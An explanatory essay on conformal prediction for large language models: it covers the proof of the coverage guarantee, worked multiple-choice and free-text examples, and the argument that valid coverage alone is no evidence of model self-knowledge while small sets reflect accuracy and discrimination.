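# What conformal prediction guarantees for language models reveal about model self-knowledge

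## What does a conformal guarantee promise, and what is self-knowledge?

Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that turns a predictive model's scores into outputs with a chosen error rate. The user picks the rate, say 10%, and supplies examples with known right answers, which the procedure uses to work out how cautious the outputs have to be. With a large language model, the guarantee can apply to a set of possible answers, to the claims kept in an edited response, or to the decision whether to answer at all. Whether such a guarantee is evidence that a model knows how far to trust its own answers depends on what the guarantee covers and on what it would mean for a model to know this.

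In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-13B, an early open model with 13 billion parameters, four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark that spans 57 subjects. Their sample chemistry question is which of these groups contains only soluble compounds: (A) chlorides, bromides and iodides, (B) sulfates, (C) hydroxides, or (D) compounds containing ammonium. The answer is D. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured each of the four letters as its next output, then rescaled these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

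Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to D, 0.25 to A, 0.15 to B and 0.05 to C (the numbers are invented). On an ordinary quiz, it would answer D. Conformal prediction instead returns an answer set, which contains every candidate whose score is low enough to pass a threshold. Kumar and colleagues score each candidate as one minus its probability, so D scores 0.45, A 0.75, B 0.85 and C 0.95.

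The threshold comes from the calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers that were not used to build the model or the score. Suppose there are 99 of these questions and the user sets the error level α at 0.1, which accepts failure 10% of the time. The procedure records only the score of the correct answer for each question. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration questions. Here that position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th score is the threshold. If that score is 0.80, the solubility question gets the answer set {A, D}. A question on which the model puts 0.93 on one option gets a set of one. If the four probabilities all lie between 0.22 and 0.28, the set includes all four options, which is valid but useless because it rules nothing out.

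### What the 90% refers to

Coverage is the probability that the answer set contains the correct answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the guarantee for a new question X with correct answer Y and answer set C(X):

1 − α ≤ P(Y is in C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit assumes that no two scores tie. With 99 calibration questions, coverage lies between 90% and 91%.

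The 90% guarantee describes how often the set contains the right answer if someone repeats the whole procedure many times, each time drawing a fresh calibration set, computing the threshold and then drawing a new question. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. It does not mean that there is a 90% chance that the answer to the solubility question is A or D. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) notes in a footnote that the probability ranges over new questions and their answers together and is not conditional on any particular question. The set {A, D} does contain the right answer to the solubility question, but the sets for some other questions will miss it. Coverage for a particular question or kind of question is called conditional coverage, a much stronger property that the basic procedure does not guarantee.

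The averaging over calibration sets also matters in practice, because most users calibrate once and keep the threshold, and their one batch of questions may happen to be easy or hard. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the coverage that a single calibration set produces. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration questions, which is about the number they recommend, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. By the same formula, 99 questions give a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a user could easily get 87% or 93%. Kumar and colleagues had as few as 50 calibration questions in some subjects, but averaged over 100 random splits of the data, they reached the 90% target in all 16 subjects they tried.

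The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new question are equally likely to have come in any order. This holds if all the questions are drawn independently from the same pool, but not if the calibration questions are about school biology and the new one is about contract law.

The score can be any function of the question and the candidate answer, and it need not come from the model that answers. For example, *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) allows an external evaluator to score the candidates. The scorer (whatever produces the score) can even be a random number generator. Angelopoulos and Bates note that random scores give random sets just large enough to reach the target coverage, which follows from the proof of the guarantee.

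Answer sets suit questions with a short list of candidate answers. For longer responses, claim filtering splits the text into separate claims and deletes those whose scores fail the threshold. The share of claims kept is called retention. A system can also use a threshold to decide whether to decline to answer, which is called abstention.

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published a first version of conformal prediction in 1998. Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou developed the version described above, which uses a separate calibration set, in 2002. Researchers in language processing applied the method to text classifiers before they applied it to large language models. Campos and colleagues counted 16 computer-science preprints from 2018 that contained the phrase "conformal prediction", and 224 from 2023.

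### What would count as self-knowledge

"Self-knowledge" has a less settled meaning than "conformal guarantee". *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on whether language models can monitor and regulate their own processing, and reports that researchers have not agreed on a definition of metacognition. Some use the term for any revision of a draft answer, others for judging one's own competence from internal representations. A narrower definition is more useful for interpreting conformal results: self-knowledge is information a model has, and can use, about which of its answers are reliable.

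That notion has three requirements. A signal from the model must separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The signal must be specific to that model, and the model must be able to use it without outside labels showing which answers were right.

The signal can be, for example, the probability on an answer letter, the agreement between repeated attempts, a pattern in the network's internal activity, or a plain statement from the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt for such statements, in which a model sees a question and its own earlier answer and must choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

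### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A score's discrimination is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. It is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right, and with confidence calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

A model that answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers and so can't help a user decide which ones to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to the average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the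 chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so the constant model scores 0.5, the same as assigning confidence at random.

A second model could have the same 70 right answers but state 90% confidence in each of them and 80% in each wrong one. Its AUROC would be 1, the maximum, but its confidence calibration would be bad, since the answers marked 80% are never right. The Brier score, a common overall measure, averages the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The two models have similar Brier scores, 0.21 for the constant one and 0.199 for the other. Lin and colleagues cite the standard decomposition that explains this. Miscalibration raises the score and separation lowers it, so models with opposite faults can end up with nearly the same total.

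An outsider can repair only one of these two faults. Anyone with a few marked answers can learn that "80%" from the miscalibrated model means "wrong" and reinterpret it. No number of marked answers will make the constant model's confidence useful for separating its right answers from its wrong ones, because it gives "70%" every time. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) draws the same distinction in an experiment, noting that replacing a stated confidence with its historical hit rate changes calibration but not the ranking within a group of equally difficult questions.

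The term "calibration" is confusing because it has three meanings here. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, observe that researchers use it both for how closely confidence matches accuracy and for how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. They use it in the second sense. In conformal prediction, a calibration set is used to set a threshold, which can be done for the constant model as well as for any other.

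Real models sometimes come close to the constant case. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a narrow task, judging the age of a text's author. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2, so it carried almost no information about individual items. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o reported higher confidence when they were wrong. Such confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree, but only someone with the answer key would know to reverse it.

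### A signal specific to the model

Discrimination alone can come from knowing which questions are generally hard. Most language models fail on obscure facts and long sums, for example. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) therefore distinguishes a model's confidence from population difficulty, which is how hard a problem is for a reference group. A model can be confident on a problem that most others get wrong, or unsure on one that most others solve.

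Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared three models of similar size and found that any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A signal that predicts one model's errors will therefore predict another's fairly well, so good discrimination proves little about self-knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues divide the information in a model's internal state into a public part, such as the topic of the question, which any other model can also extract, and a private part, such as whether the model retrieved the fact from memory. To isolate the private part, they look only at questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

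Philosophers call a related idea privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people know they feel without watching their own behaviour. It also describes a language model that seemed able to report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. But when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting was. It was inferring the temperature from the style of the text, which any reader could have done. Confidence can similarly depend on the wrong cue. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) finds that GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama are more sensitive to how famous a subject is than to whether they know the fact.

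Moran and Whiting's "individuated metacognition" requires a model to have model-specific information and to judge its ability without attempting the task. The second requirement seems too strong here, since conformal methods usually score an answer that the model has already produced.

A warning about bad answers is useful to a user even if it relies on no information private to the model. A signal of general difficulty can therefore be worth having, though it is a poor guide to which of two models should get the question. Its usefulness doesn't show that the model has self-knowledge, because an outside observer who can tell easy questions from hard ones could have issued the same warning.

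### Use without outside labels

The remaining requirement is that the model itself reads the information. Liu and colleagues divide metacognition into monitoring, which forms a judgement such as "this answer is shaky", and control, which acts on it. A model can contain information that has no effect on either. Ashuach and colleagues, for example, trained small classifiers on models' internal activity, using labels that marked which answers were correct. When such a classifier succeeds, it shows that the activity contains information about correctness, but not that the model could have found that information by itself, because the classifier needed the labels to find it.

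The conformal threshold also depends on marked questions. In the solubility example, 99 of them set the cut-off at 0.80, and the model's 0.55 for D doesn't show whether D alone is enough for a 90% target. A model that met this requirement would hedge, decline or look something up more often when it was about to be wrong, without needing an answer key.

Labels used in training are a harder case. What a model has learned from them is arguably its own by the time it gets a new question, much as a person's judgement is their own even though teachers once corrected it. The requirement rules out only labels used outside the model, where someone else fits a threshold or classifier to them and applies it.

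A conformal guarantee needs a score, a labelled calibration set and exchangeability, none of which is a form of self-knowledge. But the score often comes from the model that produced the answers, and if that model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, its answer sets should differ from those of a model that cannot. Which forms of self-knowledge, if any, does a conformal guarantee require, and which does it show?

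## Why does the guarantee hold for any model?

A conformal guarantee requires no self-knowledge from the model, because its proof depends only on the order of the scores, not on what produced them. The proof below applies to split conformal prediction, the version in the solubility example, which uses one part of the labelled data to build the score and the other to set the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) also describes a "full" version that retrains the model for every candidate answer to every new question, which is impractical for a large language model.

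### The procedure

The steps are the same as in the solubility example, but written for any score s(x, y) of a candidate answer y to a question x, where lower scores are better. The user computes the score of the correct answer to each of the n calibration questions and takes the k-th lowest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean "round up". For a new question, the answer set contains every candidate that scores q or lower.

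If k is larger than n, there is no such position, so the procedure keeps every candidate. At α = 0.1, this happens with fewer than nine calibration questions.

The calibration questions must play no part in choosing the score, but this rule is easy to break by accident. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an exercise in which someone checks which of two models makes smaller errors on the calibration set, then calibrates that model on the same data, so the guarantee no longer holds. A user who tries five prompts on the calibration questions and keeps the best has the same problem, because that prompt probably did well partly because it happened to suit those questions, and will do a little worse on new ones.

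### The rank argument

At α = 0.1, the method needs at least nine calibration questions. With nine, k = 9, so the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. The correct answer to the new question also has a score, although the user doesn't know which candidate it belongs to. The answer set misses the correct answer only if that score is higher than all nine others. If the ten questions could equally well have come in any order, each has the same chance of having the largest score, so the set misses the correct answer one time in ten.

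The general proof works the same way. Write S₁ to Sₙ for the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ for the score of the new question's correct answer. The set contains the correct answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. The n + 1 questions are exchangeable and the same score function applies to all of them, so their scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores tie, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, and it is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or lower. So:

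P(Y is in C(X)) = P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1)

Rounding up can't reduce the numerator, so coverage is at least 1 − α. Rounding adds less than one to the numerator, so coverage is below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For α = 0.1 and 99 calibration questions, the numerator is already a whole number, and coverage is exactly 90/100. With 100 questions, coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%.

The "+ 1" is there because the new question is ranked along with the calibration questions. A user with 100 calibration questions might choose the threshold that keeps the correct answer for 90 of them, but that gives coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, which is slightly too low. Moving the threshold up one position raises coverage to 91/101, or 90.1%.

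Tied scores leave the lower bound on coverage intact but can break the upper one. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) gives a proof that doesn't need distinct scores. The proof treats all n + 1 question-answer pairs as an unordered bag. By the definition of a quantile, at least a share 1 − α of the pairs score at or below the bag's (1 − α) quantile. The new pair is equally likely to be any pair in the bag, so the probability that it scores at or below that quantile is at least 1 − α. If many pairs tie at the quantile, this probability, and therefore coverage, can be much higher than 1 − α.

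The same procedure is equivalent to a significance test on each candidate. A candidate's p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own, plus one, divided by n + 1. The candidate stays if its p-value is above α. In the solubility example, the 90th of the 99 calibration scores was 0.80. Option B scores 0.85, and at most nine calibration scores can be that high, so its p-value is at most 10/100 and it drops out. Option A scores 0.75, and at least ten calibration scores are higher, so its p-value is at least 11/100 and it stays. The p-values measure how unusual each option would be as a right answer, compared with 99 known right answers, not the probability that the option is right. Angelopoulos and colleagues connect the method to tolerance regions and rank tests, which statisticians were already studying in the 1940s.

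Neither proof refers to the model's accuracy, confidence or training. Angelopoulos and Bates say the result holds even if the model is incorrect and the score is uninformative. The blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* quotes Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk making the same point about a 95% region, which is valid under exchangeability regardless of how the examples are distributed or which score is chosen.

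### Four scorers with the same coverage

In the solubility example, the threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 calibration scores. We can replace the language model with a random number generator that gives each of the four options an independent score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, leaving the rest of the set-up unchanged.

The 99 calibration scores are then uniform random numbers, and the 90th smallest is 0.90 on average. On a new question, each option has about a 90% chance of scoring below the threshold. The right answer has the same chance as the other three, so coverage is 90%. The average set contains 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 options.

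If the threshold is exactly 0.90, the generator's sets contain all four options on 66% of questions, three on 29%, and two or fewer on 5%. The four-option sets always include the right answer. The three-option sets leave out one option at random, so they include the right answer 75% of the time, and the two-option sets include it half the time. The overall average is 90%. A user could reach the same 90% without any scores by listing all four options on nine questions out of ten and none on the tenth.

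Angelopoulos and Bates address this case in their remark about random scores. They write that the guarantee always holds, but that the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score.

The guarantee holds even for a model that does worse than random. Suppose a model always ranks the right answer last of four options, and each option's score is its rank. Every calibration score is then 4, so the threshold is 4 and every prediction set contains all four options. Coverage is 100%, which is above the 91% upper limit because all the calibration scores tie.

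A model that always ranks the right answer first has a calibration score of 1 every time. Its threshold is therefore 1, so its sets contain only the right answer and its coverage is 100%. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 has a score of 0.75 every time, so its sets include every option.

Angelopoulos and Bates mention that adding a tiny random number to every score removes ties. All four scorers then have exactly the same coverage.

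| Scorer | Average set size, ties left in | Coverage, ties left in | Average set size, ties broken | Coverage, ties broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer always first | 1 | 100% | 0.9 | 90% |
| Random numbers | 3.6 | 90% | 3.6 | 90% |
| Same score for every option | 4 | 100% | 3.6 | 90% |
| Right answer always last | 4 | 100% | 3.9 | 90% |

The average of 0.9 in the top row looks odd. With ties broken, a scorer that always puts the right answer first returns a set of one on 90% of questions and an empty set on the rest, because the procedure has to reach its 10% error rate somehow. (The version with ties is obviously preferable there.)

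Only someone with an answer key would know to reverse the ranking in the bottom row, as with the models that were more confident when wrong, and they would have to learn this from questions outside the calibration set. Reversing the scores turns the bottom row into the top one, so the average set shrinks from 3.9 options to 0.9 and coverage stays at 90%.

### What the labels, exchangeability and the score contribute

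The guaranteed error rate comes from the labels. If the scores were uniformly random, anyone could calculate the cut-off of 0.90 without labels. But nobody knows in advance how a real language model's scores for right answers are distributed, so the procedure uses the labelled questions to estimate this.

The model's own reliability enters the proof only when the calibration labels are missing. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) proves a coverage guarantee from unlabelled calibration data, but it has to assume that the scores computed from the model's predicted labels are, with a stated probability, at least as high as the scores of the true labels. An overconfident model can fall far short of this assumption. Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of at least 0.95 on every question and is right 60% of the time. If the user treats its top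 answers as correct, every calibration score is 0.05 or lower, so the sets keep only options with a probability of at least 0.95. Coverage is then at most 60%. With the true labels, 40% of the calibration scores would be 0.95 or higher, and the threshold would rise to include them.

The error rate applies to new questions because they are assumed to be exchangeable with the calibration questions. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. For example, if we shuffle a fixed bank of 1,000 questions and draw 99 for calibration and one for testing, the questions are exchangeable even though each draw changes what is left in the bank. If the new question comes from somewhere else, its score may not be equally likely to take every rank, so the proof no longer holds.

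Only the order of the scores affects which answers are in the set. Squaring every score in the solubility example turns 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 into roughly 0.20, 0.56, 0.72 and 0.90. The threshold goes from 0.80 to 0.64, and the set is still {A, D}. Any other transformation that preserves the order also leaves the set unchanged, so confidence calibration does not directly affect the sets. Two models can have very different confidence levels and still get identical sets if they order all the question-answer pairs the same way.

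That ordering runs across questions as well as within them, since the threshold compares option D on solubility with the right answers to 99 other questions. Any self-knowledge the model contributes has to be in this ordering, but random numbers also supply an ordering, and the proof works with either. *JUCAL* (2026) argues that marginal coverage does not guarantee that conformal methods rank cases well, and that it indicates very little about the overall quality of an uncertainty estimate. The paper is promoting a rival way of estimating a classifier's uncertainty, but the random-number example supports it on this point.

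### Coverage for one calibration set

The 90% in these examples is an average over calibration sets as well as over questions. Coverage for a single calibration set doesn't depend on the model either, at least when the scores have no ties and the questions are independent draws from the same source, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Under these conditions, averaging over calibration sets doesn't hide any trace of self-knowledge.

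We can see why by replacing each score with the share of right answers, over all possible questions, that score at or below it. These shares are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, however the original scores were distributed. The share at the threshold is the coverage for that calibration set. With 99 calibration questions, it is the 90th smallest of 99 uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. The mean of this distribution is 0.90. Angelopoulos and colleagues give its variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which yields the standard deviation of three percentage points mentioned earlier.

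By the same distribution, about 46% of calibration sets of this size give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give less than 85%. This variation is the main objection to the usual theorem in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), because a hospital that draws an unlucky calibration set may get poor coverage from then on. Anyone who calibrates once would want a statement about their own set, such as "coverage is at least 85%, with 94% confidence". The Beta distribution provides this statement, which is the same whether the model is perfect or a random number generator.

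Published experiments usually report average coverage, which hides how much coverage varies between random splits of the data. In *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026), language models score spans of text, and the procedure uses 100 labelled samples to decide which spans to keep. Coverage stays within one percentage point of the target on all seven datasets, but each figure is an average over 400 random splits. The paper separately measures how well the scores rank the spans, which is sensible because the coverage figures can't be used to distinguish good scores from bad ones.

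### Is correct coverage evidence of self-knowledge?

Suppose a developer calibrates a model on 99 questions, tests it on 1,000 new ones, and finds the right answer in 905 of the sets. It is tempting to read this as a sign that the model knows roughly how far to trust itself. The case against that reading has four steps:

1. If the questions are exchangeable and nobody chose the score using the calibration set, coverage meets its target whatever the score is.
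2. The scores of a model with self-knowledge and those of a model without it both satisfy these conditions.
3. So valid coverage is equally probable whether or not the model has self-knowledge.
4. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis.

Valid coverage is therefore not evidence for or against self-knowledge. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the model had self-knowledge should still think so after seeing the coverage result of 905.

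The rank argument establishes step 1, and the scorers in the table illustrate step 2. Step 4 is the ordinary rule for weighing evidence, and I see little room to dispute it.

Step 3 needs a qualification about ties. Without ties, and with independent questions, the probability of getting a count of exactly 905 is the same for every scorer, because Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for the number of successes depends only on the error level and the numbers of calibration and test questions. With ties, coverage can be well above the target, by an amount that depends on the scorer. But this excess isn't a sign of self-knowledge either, since the model that always ranked the right answer first and the one that always ranked it last both reached 100%.

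To check for errors in the code, Angelopoulos and Bates advise repeating the procedure many times and comparing the average coverage with what theory predicts. For 100 independent trials, each with 99 calibration questions and 1,000 test questions, their formula gives the average a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Even an ignorant model would have reached 90%, so an average of 85% would point to a programming mistake or to questions that were not exchangeable.

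Coverage can be informative about a model when the prediction sets haven't been corrected using labels. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches the target, here 90%. In the solubility example, D and A total 0.80 and adding B brings the total to 0.95, so the set is {D, A, B}. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, these sets would reach 90% coverage without a calibration set, but Angelopoulos and Bates report that in practice they don't, because the probabilities are imperfect. Whether the sets reach the target therefore depends on the model, and conformal calibration is designed to remove that dependence.

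A natural objection is that if a procedure has a stated error rate of 10% and is wrong 10% of the time, it seems to know something about its own reliability. People would say that a weather forecaster with the same record knew how good her forecasts were.

The objection is correct that the procedure contains knowledge of reliability, but that knowledge is in the labels and the threshold computed from them. A teacher who has marked 99 of a pupil's answers can say how often the pupil is right, even if the pupil has no idea. Replacing either the model or the labels confirms this. The stated error rate is still correct if a random number generator replaces the model. But if the model's own favourite answers replace the labels, the overconfident model above covers at most 60% of questions, although the stated coverage is 90%.

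A defender of the objection could reasonably reply that the model and the threshold form one system that knows its reliability, but that knowledge would only be of a rate. Self-knowledge, as defined earlier, concerns which answers are reliable. A single threshold of 0.80 for every question doesn't contain that information, so any such information has to come from the score.

*Conformal Prediction == Bayes?* (2025) points out that conformal prediction produces a rule for forming sets, not a probability distribution over answers that a user could update. The set {A, D} doesn't indicate how likely D is compared with A. If a chemist then rules out A, the 90% does not become the probability that D is right, and the guarantee provides no new figure for that probability.

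## Do small answer sets show that a model knows when it is right?

A small answer set doesn't by itself show that a model knows its answer is right, because a set can be small for several reasons, and only some of them involve knowing which answers are reliable. Random scores reach the same coverage as good ones but need larger sets, which is why a small set can look like evidence of such knowledge. Kumar and colleagues interpret set size in roughly this way, as a measure of how uncertain the model is about a particular question.

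### How researchers build the sets

Multiple-choice questions supply the candidate answers, so the researcher only has to score them. Kumar and colleagues chose 16 subjects, ranging from marketing to formal logic. Because language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, the researchers gave LLaMA-13B each question in ten versions. Every version described the model as the world's best expert in the subject and included one solved example, and only the example changed between versions. GPT-4 wrote the examples, and the researchers checked them. For each question, they averaged the ten sets of probabilities for the letters A to D. They then calibrated on a random half of each subject's questions and tested on the other half, with α set to 0.1.

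Some commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (Ye, 2025) instead calculates p-values from how often a model picks each option.

Free text is harder, because a question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no list of options and nobody can score every possible string of words. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the list by sampling from the model. Higher scores are better in their method, which has three steps:

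1. The model generates an answer.
2. The answer joins the set unless it is too similar to one already there, or the model's own likelihood for it is too low.
3. The procedure scores the whole set, for example by the highest likelihood of any answer in it. If the score is high enough, it stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1, up to a maximum of 20 samples.

The steps need thresholds for similarity, likelihood and stopping. Sorting a single list of calibration scores can't set all three, so Quach and colleagues test many combinations on calibration questions. For each combination, they count how often the set contains no acceptable answer, then test the hypothesis that the true failure rate is above the target.

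Suppose there are 100 calibration questions and the target failure rate is 10%. A combination whose true failure rate was exactly 10% would fail on four or fewer questions about 2.4% of the time, and on five or fewer about 5.8% of the time. So at the 5% significance level, a combination passes only if it fails on at most four. Testing many combinations requires a further correction, because one might pass by luck. The procedure then picks a passing combination that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

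With at least 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen thresholds cover at least 90% of new questions. This guarantee suits a user who calibrates only once, but it requires the questions to be independent, not just exchangeable.

Quach and colleagues define "acceptable" separately for each task. For trivia questions, the answer must exactly match a reference answer, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation. For chest X-ray reports, they run an automatic labeller on the generated report and on a radiologist's report, and require all 14 labels to match.

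### When none of the samples is right

The proof that coverage holds for any scorer assumes that the right answer is among the candidates. This is always true of a four-option question, where raising the threshold far enough will include every option. The assumption can fail for free text. If a model produces 20 wrong answers, no selection from those 20 contains the right one, however good the scorer is.

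Some error levels are therefore unattainable. Suppose a model's first sample is right on 55% of questions, and at least one of its 20 samples is right on 85%. No rule for choosing among the samples can get the failure rate below 15%. The first sample alone meets any target of 45% or more, so calibration is only useful for targets between 15% and 45%. When no combination of thresholds passes the test, Quach and colleagues' method returns no answer set.

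Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the lowest attainable error level before they calibrate. They draw K samples for each of n calibration questions and count the questions with no acceptable sample. The estimated floor is

α_min = (number of questions with no acceptable sample)/(n + 1)

With 2,000 calibration questions, of which 300 have no acceptable sample, the floor is 300/2,001, or about 15%. For a target α above the floor, Li and colleagues give each sample a confidence score, where higher is better, and keep the samples that reach a threshold. They choose the strictest threshold for which (failures + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new one, together with their samples, are exchangeable.

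The formula for the floor is slightly too optimistic. Even if the procedure keeps all 20 samples for every question, the rule for choosing the threshold requires α to be at least 301/2,001, because of the extra one in the numerator. This raises the floor by almost nothing with 2,000 questions, but by about two percentage points with 50. The floor is also an estimate. If the true value is 15%, a lucky set of 2,000 questions could easily give an estimate of 14%, and a target of 14.5% would then look attainable when it isn't.

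Li and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using six datasets that included trivia, medical and financial questions. They drew 20 samples per question and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Coverage typically missed its target when the target was below the estimated floor, and met it or came close when the target was above. The floor fell by less and less as they drew more samples, and rose when they used a stricter standard for matching the reference answer.

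*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues) adds a candidate called "Everything Else", which stands for all the answers the model did not produce. This keeps every error level attainable, because a set that includes "Everything Else" counts as covering the right answer even if the samples missed it. The scoring rule admits this candidate only after all the sampled answers are in, so a set that includes it rules nothing out, just like a multiple-choice set that lists all four options.

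The aim is then to use "Everything Else" as rarely as possible. Noorani and colleagues use the Good–Turing method to estimate the probability that the right answer is still unseen, based on how many of the sampled answers have appeared only once. Twenty different answers give a much higher estimate than twenty identical ones. Their procedure keeps sampling as long as another sample would substantially reduce this probability. On three datasets and two language models, it produced fewer uninformative sets than earlier sampling methods while keeping valid coverage.

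A low floor shows that the model can usually produce the right answer within 20 attempts. But self-knowledge would mean picking out the right answer, not just generating it. Li and colleagues found that the samples often contained an acceptable answer even when the model's most likely answer was wrong.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose Models A and B both rank the right answer first on 70% of questions, second on 20% and third on 10%. Model A gives only its rankings. Model B also marks half the questions as easy and half as hard. Its first choice is always right on the easy questions. On the hard ones, the right answer is first 40% of the time, second 40% and third 20%, so the two halves average to the same 70%, 20% and 10%.

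Suppose the thresholds come from these exact percentages, with no sampling error. Lower scores are better. Model A's score for an answer is that answer's rank, and reaching 90% coverage means accepting ranks 1 and 2, so every set has two answers.

Model B can use its marks to rank answers across questions. It gives a score of 1 to the top answer on an easy question, 2 to the top answer on a hard one, 3 to the second answer on a hard one, 4 to the third answer on a hard one, and 5 to everything else. The right answer scores 1 on 50% of questions, 2 on 20%, 3 on 20% and 4 on 10%, so the threshold for 90% coverage is 3. Easy questions get one-answer sets and hard questions get two-answer sets, for an average of 1.5 answers.

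The two models are equally accurate, so the reduction of half an answer per question comes entirely from discrimination. Model B's marks separate its right top answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86. Model A's marks give no way to tell them apart, so its AUROC is 0.5.

A model can have smaller sets without being better at discriminating between its right and wrong answers. Model C ranks the right answer first on 90% of questions and second on 10%, and gives no marks. At 90% coverage, all its sets have one answer. They are smaller than Model B's, although Model C has no information about which of its answers are wrong.

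| Target coverage | Average size, Model A | Average size, Model B | Average size, Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Average set size therefore depends on both accuracy and discrimination, and the error level determines how much each matters. At 70% coverage, Models A and B have identical sets because one answer per question is enough and the marks have no effect. At 100% coverage, Models B and C have the same average set size for different reasons.

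We can isolate discrimination by keeping the rankings fixed and comparing two scoring methods at the same coverage, as in the comparison between Models A and B. One method uses only the rankings, and the other also uses the model's confidence. If the second produces smaller answer sets on average, the reduction comes from information about which questions need more answers.

But even this comparison does not show whether the information comes from the model itself. Suppose a separate classifier reads each question, without seeing Model A's answers, and attaches the same easy and hard marks. Combining Model A's rankings with these marks gives the same sets as Model B. The average set size falls from 2 to 1.5, but Model A knows no more about its own reliability than before. A record of how often other language models got each question right might also provide these marks.

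### Does this happen with real models?

Kumar and colleagues report two relationships between set size and accuracy that mean different things. The first is across subjects, with larger sets for difficult subjects such as formal logic and college chemistry than for easier ones such as marketing. Because each subject had its own calibration set, this pattern can appear even if the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones within a subject. Models A and C also differ in set size only because one is more accurate than the other.

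The second relationship is within subjects, and it is better evidence. In all 16 subjects, the model's top answer was right more often when the set was smaller. A scorer that used only rankings, like Model A's, would give every question in a subject a set of the same size, so it could not produce this pattern. Sets of one are especially informative, because they contain only the model's top answer, which makes their coverage equal to its accuracy. In most subjects this was close to 90%, well above the accuracy of the top answers overall. (With random scores, sets of one would be right only 25% of the time.)

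LLaMA-13B's probabilities therefore separated its right answers from its wrong ones. This meets one of the three requirements for self-knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities reflect something specific to LLaMA-13B or just which questions are hard for most models. The size of a question's answer set adds no information beyond the model's four answer probabilities, because the threshold is the same for every question in the subject.

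For free text, Quach and colleagues include a baseline, First-K, that corresponds to Model A. It takes the same number of samples for every question and keeps them all. They compare it with rules that use the likelihoods the model assigns to its own answers to decide when to stop sampling. When they tested LLaMA-13B on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the likelihood rules produced sets less than half the size of First-K's, averaged over the attainable error levels.

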